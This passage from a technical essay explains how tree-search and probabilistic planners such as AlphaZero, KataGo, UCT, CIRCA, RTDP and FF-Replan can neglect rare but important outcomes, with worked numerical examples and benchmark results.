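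Correct moves do sometimes get priors this low. KataGo, an open-source Go program, was introduced in *Accelerating Self-Play Learning in Go* (Wu, 2019). Its documentation shows three positions in which an older version of its network gave the correct move a tiny prior. The table applies the formula to those priors, using KataGo's published c of 1.1 and an assumed gap of 0.1.

| Prior of the correct move | Approximate visits before the first try |
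|---|---|
| 0.11% | 7,000 |
| 0.03% | 92,000 |
| 0.008% | 1,300,000 |

KataGo's full searches during its main training run stopped at 600 to 1,000 positions, so without some other mechanism they would not have tried any of these moves.

The estimate assumes that the leader's average stays steady and that nothing alters the priors. It also depends heavily on the value assigned to untried moves. *Policy Improvement by Planning with Gumbel* (Danihelka, Guez and colleagues, 2022) describes a version of AlphaZero's rule in which results run from 0 to 1 and untried moves start at 0. If the leader averages 0.6, the gap is 0.6 and the wait rises from 440,000 visits to 16 million. In a nearly lost position, where every tried move averages close to 0, the wait is much shorter. KataGo normally starts an untried move at up to 0.2 below the position's own average.

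N also counts only visits to the position where the move is available. If that position is a few moves ahead and receives 1% of the simulations, the whole search needs 100N simulations.

One visit to a move may not be enough. It doubles the denominator, so if the move's first evaluation leaves the gap at 0.1, the second visit comes only after about 1.8 million visits to the position. A sacrifice whose benefit appears only several moves later has to wait this second time. A move that looks good on its first evaluation will get more visits right away, as most of the winning moves in the Leela Chess Zero puzzles probably would have.

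A more principled formula doesn't necessarily help. Weichart describes a version that keeps UCT's logarithm and gives a bonus of c√(P ln N / (1 + n)). With the same gap, the same c and the same prior of 0.0001, the search would need about 2 × 10^19 visits before it tried an untried move.

### Trees that mislead the search

Even without a learned guide, tree search can take an extremely long time to find a good path. Coquelin and Munos proved this with a simple tree in *Bandit Algorithms for Tree Search* (2007). For example, the planner might choose to stop or continue at each of 20 steps. Stopping pays 0.95 at the first step, 0.90 at the second, and so on down to 0 at the last. Continuing through all 20 steps pays 1.

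The best path looks worse the further the search follows it. Stopping at once gives a reward of 0.95, and everything the search has found beyond the first step gives 0.90 or less, so it sends few simulations onward. Few of those continue past the next step, for the same reason. *Super-Exponential Regret for UCT, AlphaGo and Variants* (Orseau and Munos, 2024) repairs an oversight in the original proof and extends it to AlphaZero's rule. With equal priors and an exploration constant of 4, the search must visit the position eight steps along at least 4,096 times before it first collects the full reward. Each position nearer the start needs at least (n/40)² visits, where n is the number of visits to the position after it. The minimum therefore rises to about 10,000 visits one step back, then 69,000, 3 million and 5 billion, with four steps still to go. By the paper's formula, the whole search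 needs at least 2^256 simulations, or about 10^77, while an exhaustive search would have to check only about a million endpoints. (The paper's worked example gives 2^2048, which doesn't follow from the formula.)

UCT's original rule has an even worse bound, a tower of exponentials whose height grows with the depth of the tree. This is because the bonus was designed for bandit problems, where each option's rewards follow a fixed distribution. In a tree, an option's rewards change as the search below it improves, so an early average can be much too low, and the bonus may be too small to make up for it.

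This worst case is artificial. Orseau and Munos point out that a program that never revisits a finished path would escape the bound, so they also consider an endless version of the tree, where avoiding finished paths doesn't help. UCT can do well on ordinary trees. Kocsis and Szepesvári tested it on random game trees, including trees with two moves per position and a depth of 20. It found the correct move after examining about as many endpoints as alpha-beta search, and the number needed grew roughly with the square root of the size of the tree. Experiments can test how often real problems resemble the misleading tree, for instance by using chess traps, where a natural-looking move loses to one precise line of play.

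### Why convergence is weak reassurance

Kocsis and Szepesvári also proved that UCT's chance of choosing the wrong action falls to zero as the number of simulations goes to infinity. The misleading tree doesn't contradict this, because 10^77 simulations is still a finite number. But the theorem guarantees little for a fixed budget. It bounds the chance of error by a constant times (1/t)^k, where t is the number of simulations and k is (ρ/2)(Δ/36)². Δ is the gap between the best two actions, and ρ is a constant that the theorem leaves unspecified. With ρ = 1 and a gap of 0.1, k is about 0.000004, so halving the bound takes about 2^259,000 times as many simulations. UCT usually performs far better than this bound guarantees.

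*Non-Asymptotic Analysis of Monte Carlo Tree Search* (2019) notes that the proof requires results to cluster tightly around their averages in a way that is unlikely to hold in general. Separately, Asai and Wissow point out that UCT's bonus assumes values within a known, fixed range. The estimated costs in their planning problems have no such range, and increasing c doesn't fix this.

Coquelin and Munos proposed safer rules. One enlarges the bonus for positions with many steps still ahead of them, which reduces the worst case to a single exponential in the depth but slows the search on easy problems. If every path on one side of the tree has reward 0 and every path on the other has reward 1, ordinary UCT soon concentrates its visits on the better side, whereas the safer rule divides them almost equally for a time that grows exponentially with depth. Another rule cuts branches early by assuming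 that neighbouring paths have similar values. It works well when they do, but a single excellent path among poor ones violates the assumption.

### Root noise and forced visits

To compensate for low priors, AlphaZero adds random noise during self-play training to the priors at the root, the position where it must choose a move. KataGo uses the same method, replacing each prior P with 0.75P + 0.25η, where η comes from a Dirichlet distribution, a standard way of dividing a total of 1 into random shares. According to KataGo's documentation, on an empty full-size board this is roughly like picking ten moves at random and raising each one's prior by 2.5 percentage points. A particular move gets such a boost in about one search in thirty. With the boost, the search first tries a low-prior move after a few dozen visits instead of hundreds of thousands.

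Most of the moves that the noise boosts are bad, so KataGo's developers now direct half of it towards low-prior moves that rank above almost all the other legal moves the network has dismissed. They had noticed that even correct moves with very low priors ranked this way. In the documentation, they call the evidence merely suggestive because they have not tested the change in controlled runs.

If a move's first visit gives a bad evaluation, the search can still drop it. Wu therefore added forced visits. Once a move at the root has received one visit, KataGo gives it at least √(2PN) visits, where P is the move's prior after noise and N is the total number of visits. With a prior of 2.5% and 600 total visits, that is between five and six. A move whose prior stays at 0.0001 gets no extra visits from this formula, so it still depends on the noise for its first visit. Forced visits take a small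 part of the budget from other moves, and their share shrinks as the search grows. Wu also removes most of them from the training data so that the network doesn't learn to recommend bad moves that the search was forced to try.

Trudeau and Bowling (2023) point out in *Targeted Search Control in AlphaZero for Effective Policy Improvement* that AlphaZero's exploration noise affects only the root, and that the program deliberately varies its choice of moves only near the start of each training game. It therefore explores late positions poorly. Their own program starts many training games from stored positions from all stages of play, and it learned faster than AlphaZero at Connect Four and on a small Go board. *Uncertainty-Guided Exploration for Efficient AlphaZero Training* proposes a related method that branches off from uncertain positions and plays out the search's second choices.

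Noise also doesn't correct a mistaken evaluation. KataGo's documentation describes how a search that keeps undervaluing a tactic fills the training data with examples of avoiding it, which pushes the move's prior towards zero. Noise slows this process but doesn't prevent it.

### Sampling moves without replacement

Danihelka and colleagues replaced the noise with a method backed by a proof. They begin with an example in which three moves are worth 0, 0 and 1, and the guide gives them priors of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2. A planner that spends its two simulations on the two most likely moves always gets 0. Picking a move at random according to the priors would earn 0.2 on average, so the search makes the program worse.

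Their method, Gumbel AlphaZero, draws a random set of different moves, favoring those with higher priors. It adds a random number from a Gumbel distribution to the logarithm of each move's prior and takes the moves with the highest totals. In the example, the good move is among the two drawn about 49% of the time. The program then compares the drawn moves by their values together with the same random numbers and priors, so a move needs a better value to displace the one the guide alone would have picked.

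When the budget allows several visits per move, the program repeatedly discards the weaker half of the set. *Deep reinforcement learning uncovers processes for separating azeotropic mixtures without prior knowledge* (2023), which applies the method to chemical engineering, gives a typical schedule.

In that paper's version, a search with 200 simulations starts with 16 moves and cuts them to 8, then 4, then 2. Each remaining move gets 3 simulations in the first round, 6 in the second, 12 in the third and 28 in the fourth.

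Drawing without replacement gives unlikely moves a better chance of being examined. Suppose the guide divides 99% of its prior equally among ten moves and gives each of a hundred others 0.0001. A draw of 16 moves will nearly always include the ten favourites and six of the others, so each unlikely move is examined in about 6% of searches. AlphaZero's rule without noise would not reach such a move in 200 visits if the gap were 0.1.

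MuZero, a successor to AlphaZero that learns its own model of the game, failed to learn on a small Go board when trained with 16 or fewer simulations per move. Gumbel MuZero learned reliably with two. On the full-size board with 400 simulations, Gumbel MuZero did at least as well as MuZero, so the main benefit comes when the budget is small compared with the number of available moves.

The proof guarantees only that the chosen move is, on average, at least as good as one drawn from the guide, not that the program finds the best move or examines any particular one. The proof also requires correct values for the moves examined, a condition that *Iterative Gumbel Planning for Continuous Control* (2026) repeats when it builds on the method. The random draw happens only at the root, so it doesn't help the program find an opponent's unlikely reply two moves later.

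### Searching where the estimates are uncertain

Another approach gives more visits to options whose values are uncertain. Weichart's version of AlphaZero's rule does this by making part of the bonus proportional to the spread of an option's results so far. In his tests it matched or beat the standard rule without extra computation. But the spread of past results is a poor guide to events that the search has not yet sampled. If the hospital robot's rollouts all miss the bed, for example, the measured spread is zero, and that part of the bonus disappears.

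Greshler and colleagues, whose search did well only when its uncertainty estimates were accurate, start instead from beliefs about the whole tree. One of their methods examines each path with a probability equal to its current chance of being the best. They prove an upper limit on the total loss from exploring poor first moves, and this limit is lower when the initial beliefs strongly favor a few paths. Without useful initial beliefs, the limit can be worse than the result of a blind search.

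The guarantee is also an average over all possible trees, weighted by the probability the planner assigns to each. A tree with a probability of one in 10,000 contributes only a ten-thousandth of its loss to that average. The search can therefore satisfy the guarantee and still do very badly whenever that tree is the real one.

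## Early planners that left out improbable states on purpose

A planner could avoid neglecting any case by working out in advance what to do in all of them. Schoppers (1987), in *Universal Plans for Reactive Robots in Unpredictable Environments*, called the result a universal plan. A robot with such a plan does not search while it acts, but reads its sensors and takes the action the plan gives for that situation. Ginsberg, in *Universal Planning* (1989), objected that the number of situations grows too fast. Thirty yes-or-no sensors can distinguish about a billion situations, and the stored plan will in general roughly double in size with each sensor added. Schoppers replied in *In Defense of Reaction Plans as Caches* (1989) that a faster response was worth some extra storage. In *Estimating Reaction Plan Size* (1994), he added that a plan can stay small by exploiting the structure of a problem.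 A world of N toy blocks has about N^N states, but his plans for it grew only as N³. Jonsson and Backstrom, in *On the Size of Reactive Plans* (1996), proved that such plans cannot always be compact, quick to consult and sure to reach any reachable goal all at once, unless a widely believed conjecture in complexity theory is false.

Ginsberg accepted that a planner could prepare for all the "reasonably likely contingencies", as long as it could replan when something else happened. Three planning methods from the 1990s take this middle course but differ in how they decide which contingencies to leave out.

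### Planning until success is likely enough

Goldman and Boddy's *Epsilon-Safe Planning* (1994) describes a planner that lets the user set an acceptable chance of failure, ε, and searches for a plan that succeeds with probability at least 1 − ε. The plan is a tree that branches wherever an action could have more than one outcome, and the probability of a branch is the product of the probabilities of the outcomes along it. The planner always extends the most probable unfinished branch, because finishing that one could add the most to the plan's chance of success. It stops when the probabilities of the finished branches add up to at least 1 − ε.

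Goldman and Boddy agreed that weighing each outcome by its utility would be better in principle, but planners had no automatic way to turn goals into utilities. They took the idea of ε from engineers of risky systems, who often specify a maximum failure rate instead. This limit counts every failure the same. Because the corridor route is clear on 98% of trips, the hospital robot's planner could stop after planning that route with ε at 5%, whether the parcel was blood or laundry.

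This rule sets a target rather than a budget, so a newly discovered hazard doesn't have to take effort away from existing cases. If the hazard lowers a plan's chance of success from 96% to 94%, a planner with a 95% target keeps working. But it next finishes the most probable open branch, which may be unrelated to the new hazard.

The rule also depends on correct probabilities, which are hard to get when several failures share a cause. In Goldman and Boddy's example, a skier can drive to one resort or, if that road is blocked, to another. A blizzard occurs with probability 0.1. Each road is clear with probability 0.1 in a blizzard and 0.999 otherwise, so the first road is clear with probability 0.1 × 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.999, or 0.9091.

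The simplest version of the planner treats the two roads as independent, so it calculates the chance that both are blocked as 0.0909², or about 0.8%. The correct figure is 0.1 × 0.9² + 0.9 × 0.001², or 8.1%, about ten times as high. With ε at 5%, the planner would include both roads, calculate a 99.2% chance of success and stop. The skier's real chance of reaching a resort is 91.9%, so the plan misses its target, and the planner has wrongly discarded the case in which both roads are blocked.

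The second road adds less than one percentage point to the chance of success. If the skier finds the first road blocked, there is a 99% chance that a blizzard blocked it and an 89% chance that the other road is blocked too. More backups of the same kind would make the planner's estimate worse. With a third road, it would calculate a 0.08% chance that all three are blocked, when the true figure is 7.3%.

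Goldman and Boddy offer two solutions. In the first, the engineer adds the blizzard to the state description and gives the planner separate probabilities for each kind of weather. This works for a few dependencies, but it becomes unwieldy when there are many, and it fails when the skier can't observe the shared cause. The second, more general method builds a probability model alongside the plan and recalculates the chance of each branch as the plan grows. A planner with this model would find that the second road hardly helps, and could then look for a better option, such as listening to the weather report first and flying to Switzerland if there is a blizzard.

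The paper reports no experiments, and its authors were still implementing the method for a NASA project on satellite images. But the blizzard calculation doesn't need an experiment. Whenever failures tend to happen together, a planner that assumes they are independent will underestimate the chance of a joint failure, and it may leave that case out because of that underestimate.

### A small map with one state for everything else

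In *Planning With Deadlines in Stochastic Domains* (1993), Dean, Kaelbling and colleagues built a planner that works out a full policy for a small part of the world and treats the rest as a single state. They tested it on a simulated robot that had to find its way around an office floor. The robot could face four ways in each of 166 locations, which makes 664 states. In most places, its moves and turns succeeded 80% of the time. When they failed, it might overshoot, turn too far or slip sideways. Each step carried a penalty of 1 until the robot reached its goal.

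The planner first finds a chain of states from the robot's position to the goal by following the most probable outcome of each action. Dean and colleagues call the set of states under consideration the envelope. The planner treats everything outside the envelope as a single state called OUT. If an action keeps the robot inside the envelope with probability 0.95, it leads to OUT with probability 0.05.

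The planner then repeats a cycle until its time runs out. It computes the best policy for the current envelope, simulates that policy to find which outside states the robot is most likely to enter, and adds some of these to the envelope. Each new computation starts from the previous policy, so it usually needs only two or three rounds of improvement. If the robot leaves the envelope, it follows simple default actions or, where time allows, calls the planner again.

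The planner also needs a value for OUT. If the robot can replan after reaching an unexpected state, Dean and colleagues suggest using that state's estimated value, minus a penalty for the time spent planning. But before the robot sets out, the planner has to use a single number for every state outside the envelope, whether harmless or disastrous.

One of the outside states on their map was a stairwell that the robot could fall into and never leave. In the run they illustrate, the planner gave OUT, and therefore the stairwell, a value of −4,000. A robot stuck there would lose 1 per step forever, which at that run's discount factor of 0.999999 is a value of −1,000,000, or 250 times as bad as the planner's figure. While the stairwell was outside the envelope, the planner chose the shortest path. Once the cycle had added the stairwell, the policy went around it to the north, and after the surrounding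 states were added too, the robot took a longer but safer route.

If the shortest path carried a one-in-10,000 chance of falling into the stairwell, the planner would count that risk as 0.4 of a step with the stairwell outside the envelope and as 100 steps with it inside. A ten-step detour would therefore look worthwhile only with the stairwell inside. But the cycle adds states in order of probability, so harmless states that are more likely are added before a fatal but unlikely one, and the planner may reach its deadline before adding the fatal state.

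A larger penalty for entering OUT would protect the robot from the stairwell, but it would also discourage the robot from entering every other unexamined state. In the journal version, *Planning Under Time Constraints in Stochastic Domains* (1995), Dean and colleagues adjusted how strongly the planner avoided OUT by giving the robot some chance of returning from it. They had no exact method for setting this chance, but they easily found a value that worked reasonably well.

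The planner in the journal version runs while the robot moves and has limited time to produce each policy, so it removes some states from the envelope as it adds others. Dean and colleagues warn against removing every state that the robot is unlikely to reach. The robot may be unlikely to reach the stairwell only because the current policy steers around it. If the planner removes the stairwell, it also removes the reason for the detour, and its next policy may take the shortest path again.

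To avoid this, the planner removes unlikely states only if they also have a lower value than the robot's present state. Dean and colleagues intended this test to pick out places the robot had already passed. The test alone doesn't fully solve the problem, since a stairwell also has a low value. Any planner that prunes by probability has this difficulty, because a case may be rare precisely because the plan handles it well.

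In 620 reported runs with random starting points and goals, the envelope planner on average had a good policy early, and it typically came close to the best possible policy before a standard method had finished solving the whole map. For the journal version, Dean and colleagues varied the map size, the time available per action, the reliability of the robot's actions and the number of places where it could get stuck. Across hundreds of combinations, they compared the planner with other methods, including two simple ones that follow a single path and replan only after leaving it.

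The simple methods did better than the researchers expected, because the robot could usually reverse its last few moves. They fell behind as the robot's actions became less reliable and its mistakes harder to undo. The envelope planner did best in most cases, and its advantage grew as the problems became harder. Danger slowed it more than noise or a larger map did. These results come from maps with many possible routes and few traps on most of them. Dean and colleagues recommend the method for "relatively benign" domains, where leaving out an unlikely state does the least damage.

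### Fitting reactions into a fixed schedule

In the simulated office, a larger plan took longer to compute but no longer to carry out. On an aircraft's control computer, the plan must also fit into a fixed schedule while it runs. *Plan Development using Local Probabilistic Models* (Atkins, Durfee and Shin, 1996) studies this problem with CIRCA (Cooperative Intelligent Real-time Control Architecture), a system that flew a simulated aircraft. One part of CIRCA makes plans, and another runs each plan as a repeating loop of sensor checks and reactions. A reaction that prevents a crash must meet a deadline, and the loop has room for only a limited number of reactions.

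CIRCA makes a plan as follows:

1. Starting from the aircraft's present state, the planner works out what could happen next. Each event has a probability that depends on how long the aircraft has been in that state, and the planner examines the most probable states first.
2. Wherever an event could cause a crash, the planner adds a reaction that is certain to run in time. Elsewhere, it may add actions that bring the aircraft closer to its goal.
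3. Once the planner has a route to the goal and a reaction for every crash it can foresee, it gives the scheduler the reactions, their deadlines and their longest possible running times.
4. If the scheduler can't fit everything in, the planner deletes the least likely events, along with all the states that only they lead to, and plans again.
5. If the scheduler still fails when only fairly likely events remain, the planner gives up and the aircraft continues with its last plan.

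Atkins and colleagues give flying into a tornado as an example of an event to delete. The aircraft could lose any part of its structure and end up at any height and angle, so even listing the possible results would be difficult. If such events were kept, CIRCA might produce no plan, because it accepts only plans that prevent every crash it considers.

A made-up example shows how planning for one event can leave no time for another. Suppose the loop must finish within one second. Recovering lost altitude takes 0.4 seconds, avoiding other aircraft takes 0.3, and lowering a failed landing gear takes 0.4. The total is 1.1 seconds, so CIRCA deletes the least likely event, the gear failure, which leaves 0.7 seconds of reactions. Engineers then add a reaction to sudden gusts that takes 0.35 seconds, bringing the total to 1.05. If nearby traffic is less common than gusts, CIRCA deletes the traffic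 too.

Displacement is abrupt here because a reaction with a deadline is either in the schedule or not, whereas under the ideal division of effort a new case often takes a little effort from several others. In this example, the aircraft has lost all its protection against traffic because the loop was 0.05 seconds too long, and 0.25 seconds of the loop now go unused.

Improbable events also increase the computation needed for planning. In one simulated flight, the landing gear was down from the start and the plan included no action to raise it, but the gear had a very small chance of failing at any moment. Adding this event doubled the state diagram, because every situation now had a version with the gear up. When the cutoff was above the probability of gear failure, CIRCA examined at most half as many states as its older version, which did not use probabilities. Ten such failures, if they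 could occur in any combination, would multiply the diagram by about a thousand, the same growth that Ginsberg objected to.

Atkins and colleagues acknowledge in a footnote that they chose which states to delete by probability alone. They hoped that later versions would also consider how close a state was to failure and how soon the aircraft might reach it. In the made-up schedule, using probability alone could remove the more useful reaction. If gusts occur on 5% of flights and, without a reaction, cause a crash once in 1,000 times, they add 0.005 percentage points to the chance of a crash. If traffic appears on 1% of flights and, without a reaction, causes a crash one time in ten, it adds 0.1 percentage points. CIRCA would keep the reaction to gusts, although the reaction to traffic prevents twenty times as many crashes and takes less time to run.

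CIRCA's probabilities can also be too low. To save time, the planner doesn't update the probability of a state it has already examined, so it misses the risk that builds up when an aircraft repeats part of its route. Atkins and colleagues point out that this shortcut never makes a probability too high. Underestimates are less worrying when the planner is choosing a route to the goal than when it is deciding which states to delete. For example, a hazard with a 0.5% chance on each circuit of a holding pattern has a chance of almost 2% over four circuits, but a planner that counts only one circuit will delete it if the cutoff is 1%.

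### Noticing a state the plan left out

An aircraft can still reach a state that the planner deleted from its plan. Atkins, Durfee and Shin, in *Detecting and Reacting to Unplanned-for World States* (1996), concluded that a system can't tell that it is no longer prepared for its situation unless its plan includes checking for this. The part of CIRCA that flies the aircraft does only what is in its loop, so it won't respond to a failed landing gear if nothing in the loop reads the gear sensor.

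After finishing its normal plan, the planner therefore adds tests for three classes of unhandled state.

| Class | Why the plan doesn't handle it | Landing-gear example |
|---|---|---|
| Dead end | The plan keeps the aircraft safe but has no route from there to the goal | The aircraft holds its altitude with the gear up and never lands |
| Removed | The planner deleted the state as unlikely because the schedule was full | Lowering the gear takes too long to fit in with the other tasks of landing |
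| Imminent failure | The planner found no way to reach the state, but one event leads from it to a crash | No event in the plan raises the gear, but landing with it up causes a crash |

A state can be in more than one class. For each class, the planner lists the states and uses a standard learning algorithm to find a short set of sensor checks that distinguishes them from the states the plan covers. If a check shows that the aircraft is in one of the listed states, the loop sends the sensor readings back to the planner, which makes a new plan.

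The checks have to run in the same loop as the reactions, so even a case that the planner leaves out can take up time in the schedule. But a check can take much less time than a full reaction. In the made-up schedule, before the engineers added gusts, the 0.3 seconds left in the loop were too short for the gear reaction but might have been enough to read the gear sensor.

CIRCA tests for imminent-failure states however unlikely they are, because the next event could be a crash. The severity of a failure therefore affects what the system checks for, but not what it deletes. Listing these states can take a lot of work, since the planner has to write out every combination of conditions that could lead directly to a crash. The quality of the list also depends on the planner's knowledge of what causes crashes.

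These tests can also compensate for some gaps in the planner's model. In one of the test flights, the model contained no event that could raise the gear, so a larger search budget would not have revealed the danger. But it did include the fact that landing with the gear up causes a crash, which was enough for the planner to create a test. The planner can't create a test for a hazard that the model has no way to describe, such as ice on the wings if nothing in the model represents it. Atkins and colleagues leave such cases aside.

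They tried the tests on seven simulated flights in which the landing gear went up just after the start of the final approach. Both flights without detection crashed. One landed with its gear up, and the other entered a dead-end state that the planner had classed as safe and flew straight ahead until it ran out of fuel. Four of the five flights with detection landed safely. In three of these, the new plan sent the aircraft around for another approach and lowered the gear on the way. The other two flights with detection had no action for lowering the gear. One landed safely because its gear happened to lock into place by itself, and the other circled until it ran out of fuel.

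In one of the successful flights, CIRCA's first plan included a reaction to gear failure, but lowering the gear was slow and the scheduler couldn't fit it in with the other tasks of the final approach. The planner therefore deleted the failure state, the failure happened anyway, and a test detected it. The seven flights show that this can happen and that detection can help. They don't show how often a deleted state would occur on real flights, or how often deleting it would cause a crash, because the researchers chose the failure and made it happen every time. Measuring those rates would require a record of many ordinary flights, including those on which nothing went wrong.

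Detection also helps only if there is time to replan. The aircraft keeps moving while the planner works, so CIRCA first finds all the states the aircraft could reach in the meantime and makes a plan that can start from any of them. Atkins and colleagues assumed that the aircraft was high enough, and far enough from the runway, for the new plan to be ready before touchdown. If the gear had failed a few seconds before landing, the test could have detected it too late to replan. They suggest limiting the time spent on replanning, or adding emergency actions to the original plan where possible. But emergency actions need room in the loop, and the gear failure was deleted because there wasn't enough.

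## Benchmark tests of planners that favour likely outcomes

In the CIRCA flights, the researchers made the landing gear fail every time. Benchmarks, which are sets of problems that several planners attempt many times, give a fairer measure of the harm from neglecting rare events, because a simulator produces each event as often as the problem description specifies and no opponent steers the planner towards its weak points. A planner that ignores a 2% risk therefore meets the bad outcome about 2% of the times it takes that risk.

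### Updating the states that simulated trips reach

Real-time dynamic programming (RTDP), which Andrew Barto and colleagues introduced in 1995, works out a policy by running simulated trips from the starting state. It keeps a table of estimated costs to the goal, which should start no higher than the true costs. Bonet and Geffner, in *Solving Stochastic Shortest-Path Problems with RTDP*, describe one trip as follows:

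1. For each action available in the current state, the planner adds the action's own cost to the estimated costs of the states it could lead to, weighted by their probabilities.
2. It picks the action with the lowest total and stores that total as the current state's new estimate.
3. It draws one outcome of that action at random, moves to the resulting state and repeats the process until it reaches the goal.

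Because the estimates start low, the planner tries actions that look good and raises their estimates if they turn out to be worse than they looked. It can ignore large areas that only poor actions lead to.

Suppose the hospital robot is carrying blood, and the initial estimates include travel time but not the harm of a late delivery. The planner estimates 4.16 minutes for the corridor and 6 for the courtyard, so every simulated trip takes the corridor. The corridor estimate includes the chance of a blocked door, but counts it as a 12-minute trip rather than the equivalent of 200 minutes. The planner corrects this only when a simulated trip encounters the bed blocking the door, which takes 50 trips on average. The corridor's estimate then rises to 7.92 and the planner switches to the courtyard. If reaching the harmful state required two such one-in-fifty events, the average wait would be 2,500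 trips.

In *Labeled RTDP*, Bonet and Geffner (2003) observed that RTDP often finds a good policy early but tends to ignore unlikely paths, so its estimates settle slowly. They label a state as solved once its estimate and those of all the states the current policy could reach from it have settled, meaning that recalculating each estimate changes it by less than a small tolerance. Simulated trips stop when they reach a solved state.

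The planner tends to solve the likely states first, since it visits them most, and once they are labelled, later trips spend little time there. The check that assigns the labels also follows every possible outcome of the chosen actions, however improbable, so it doesn't rely on chance to reach the unlikely ones. In the robot's case, the first check of the starting state would reach the blocked door and correct its estimate, which is far too low. The planner could then switch to the courtyard after a trip or two instead of about fifty. A check that fails to label a state still improves at least one estimate, so the number of trips needed has an upper limit, which ordinary RTDP lacks.

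In Bonet and Geffner's tests, labelled RTDP converged orders of magnitude faster than ordinary RTDP. Even when all its initial estimates were zero, it was often faster than value iteration, which recalculates every state in repeated sweeps. Their other report applies a similar labelling rule to a simulated racing car whose controls fail one time in ten. On the second of three tracks, RTDP with this rule needed about a hundredth as many updates as value iteration and about a tenth of the time. On the third track, value iteration couldn't solve the full problem on their computer.

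The advantage depends on the problem. Buffet and Aberdeen, in *Robust Planning with (L)RTDP*, tested the labelled version on the weak car that must rock its way out of a valley, with the car's positions and speeds divided into a grid of 1,024 states. It found a good policy quickly but needed 6.76 million updates to converge, compared with 2.83 million for value iteration. In another of their experiments, the labelled version converged faster. Labelling reduces the computation needed to cover unlikely paths, but a planner that runs out of time before converging may still have wrong estimates for some of them.

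Labelling also ignores how much an unsettled state matters. *Focused Real-Time Dynamic Programming for MDPs* (Smith and Simmons, 2006) introduces Focused RTDP, which keeps an upper and a lower bound on each state's value and simulates the outcomes that add most to the uncertainty about good policies. If continuing from the blocked door could take anywhere from 9 to 197 minutes, the door contributes 0.02 × 188, or about 3.8 minutes, to the uncertainty about the corridor. The clear corridor takes a known time and contributes nothing. The search would therefore examine the blocked door first, although it is 49 times less likely.

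All these methods rely on the model's probabilities, which may be wrong. Buffet and Aberdeen replace each probability with a range and plan for the worst case within it. In their small example, one action costs 1 per attempt and reaches the goal 30% of the time, for an expected cost of 3.33. Another costs slightly less per attempt, and its success rate is also estimated at 30% but could be from 10% to 50%. Its expected cost is 2.90 if the estimate is right and 8.90 if the rate is 10%. A planner that uses only the best estimate picks the second action, which saves 0.43 if the estimate is right but adds 5.57 if the rate is 10%.

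### FF-Replan and the planning competitions

RTDP can take its initial estimates from a simplified problem. Bonet and Geffner replace each uncertain action with one certain action for each possible outcome, then calculate the best route to the goal as if the planner could choose the outcome. This gives an optimistic estimate, which RTDP then corrects through simulated trips.

*FF-Replan* (Yoon, Fern and Givan, 2007) describes a program that removes all the probabilities from a problem and gives the result to FF, a fast planner for problems without chance. The program follows FF's plan until something unexpected happens, then makes a new plan from its current state. It has no equivalent of the envelope planner's OUT state, so it makes no allowance for what it leaves out.

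FF-Replan has two versions. The first assumes that each action always has its most likely outcome. The second lets FF pick whichever outcome helps most, however unlikely. Both versions plan a four-minute trip down the corridor for the hospital robot, whether it is carrying blood or laundry.

The first version won the 2004 International Probabilistic Planning Competition, where most of the other entries, unlike it, reasoned about probabilities. Each planner had 15 minutes to make 30 attempts at each problem. Yoon and colleagues give results for 20 problems, on which the winner succeeded in 414 of 600 attempts. But 14 of the problems involved stacking blocks or delivering boxes, where a dropped block or a wrong turn wastes only a little time. The winner succeeded in 86% of its attempts at these and 30% at the other six. The table shows the results of both versions on five of those six. Yoon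 and colleagues ran the second version later for comparison.

| Problem | Most likely outcome | Most helpful outcome | Best other planner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Driving with flat tyres, help available at a cost | 30 | 30 | 30 |
| Driving with flat tyres, no help available | 7 | 7 | 30 |
| Stacking blocks that may explode | 3 | 5 | 0 |
| Tower of Hanoi with a risky shortcut | 0 | 11 | 17 |
| Travel in which each attempt to finish a step usually fails | 0 | 30 | 30 |

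(Successes out of 30 attempts.)

The two driving problems are close to a controlled experiment because they differ mainly in whether the car can call for help. In both, one route has spare tyres and the other doesn't. With help available, a flat tyre on the wrong route is a setback but doesn't end the trip, and both versions of the replanner always arrived. Without help, they arrived less than a quarter of the time, while another planner never failed. As with the simulated office robot, replanning worked well only when the planner could recover from its mistakes.

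The travel problem shows that ignoring a low-probability outcome can also make a planner fail when that outcome is good. Each step takes many attempts, so the version that assumes the most likely outcome plans for every attempt to fail and finds no route. The other version assumes success, tries again after each failure and always reaches the destination.

FF-Replan did not enter the 2006 competition, which had four teams (Bonet and Givan, 2006). When Yoon and colleagues ran its second version on the same problems, it succeeded in an average of 77% of attempts across the nine problem types, compared with 54% for the official winner. It came first on five types, three of which could trap a planner permanently.

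Yoon and colleagues found these results less impressive than they looked. The 2006 version of the exploding blocks gave planners much less reason to consider explosions than the 2004 version had. Many of the tyre problems needed no careful choice of route, and on some of the others FF-Replan seems to have avoided flat tyres by luck. Yoon and colleagues concluded that most of the competition problems didn't test the full difficulty of planning under uncertainty. They suggested that organisers use a replanner to help design some future problems, to make sure that it does badly on them.

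Little and Thiebaux (2007), in *Probabilistic planning vs replanning*, extended the same criticism to the design of benchmarks. Planners that ignored risk had rarely done worse in the competitions because of it, so success there was weak evidence that risk could be ignored. They proposed problems in which ignoring risk does lead to failure, including one where a car crosses a triangular road map with spare tyres at only some of the stops. Suppose a short route has five stretches and no spares, a longer one has ten stretches and a spare at every stop, and each stretch carries a 10% chance of a flat. The short route succeeds with probability 0.9^5, or 59%, and the longer one always succeeds. FF-Replan takes the short route because it assumes that no tyre will go flat, and if one does, replanning cannot help because the car has no spare.

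The results and the criticism are compatible. FF-Replan ignored probabilities, which saved enough computation to solve large problems on which more careful planners ran out of time, and in many of these problems the neglected outcomes did little damage. The disagreement was over how common such problems are outside competitions, and competition scores can't resolve it.

Yoon and colleagues also tried a simple fix. For each available action, the program simulates taking it and then following FF-Replan, repeats this several times, and compares the average lengths of the resulting plans. This one step of lookahead significantly improved the results on the exploding-blocks problems from the 2006 planning competition.

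They proposed another repair, hindsight optimisation, in which the program repeatedly draws a complete random future, finds the best plan for it, and notes that plan's first action. It then takes the action it has noted most often. This method accounts for how likely each future is, but ignores how much worse one route is than another. For a robot carrying blood, the corridor is the better route in 98% of futures, so the program chooses it, although the courtyard has the lower expected cost. If the program instead averaged each route's cost over the same futures, it would choose correctly, provided that it drew enough futures to include the bed.

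### Allowing a limited number of exceptions

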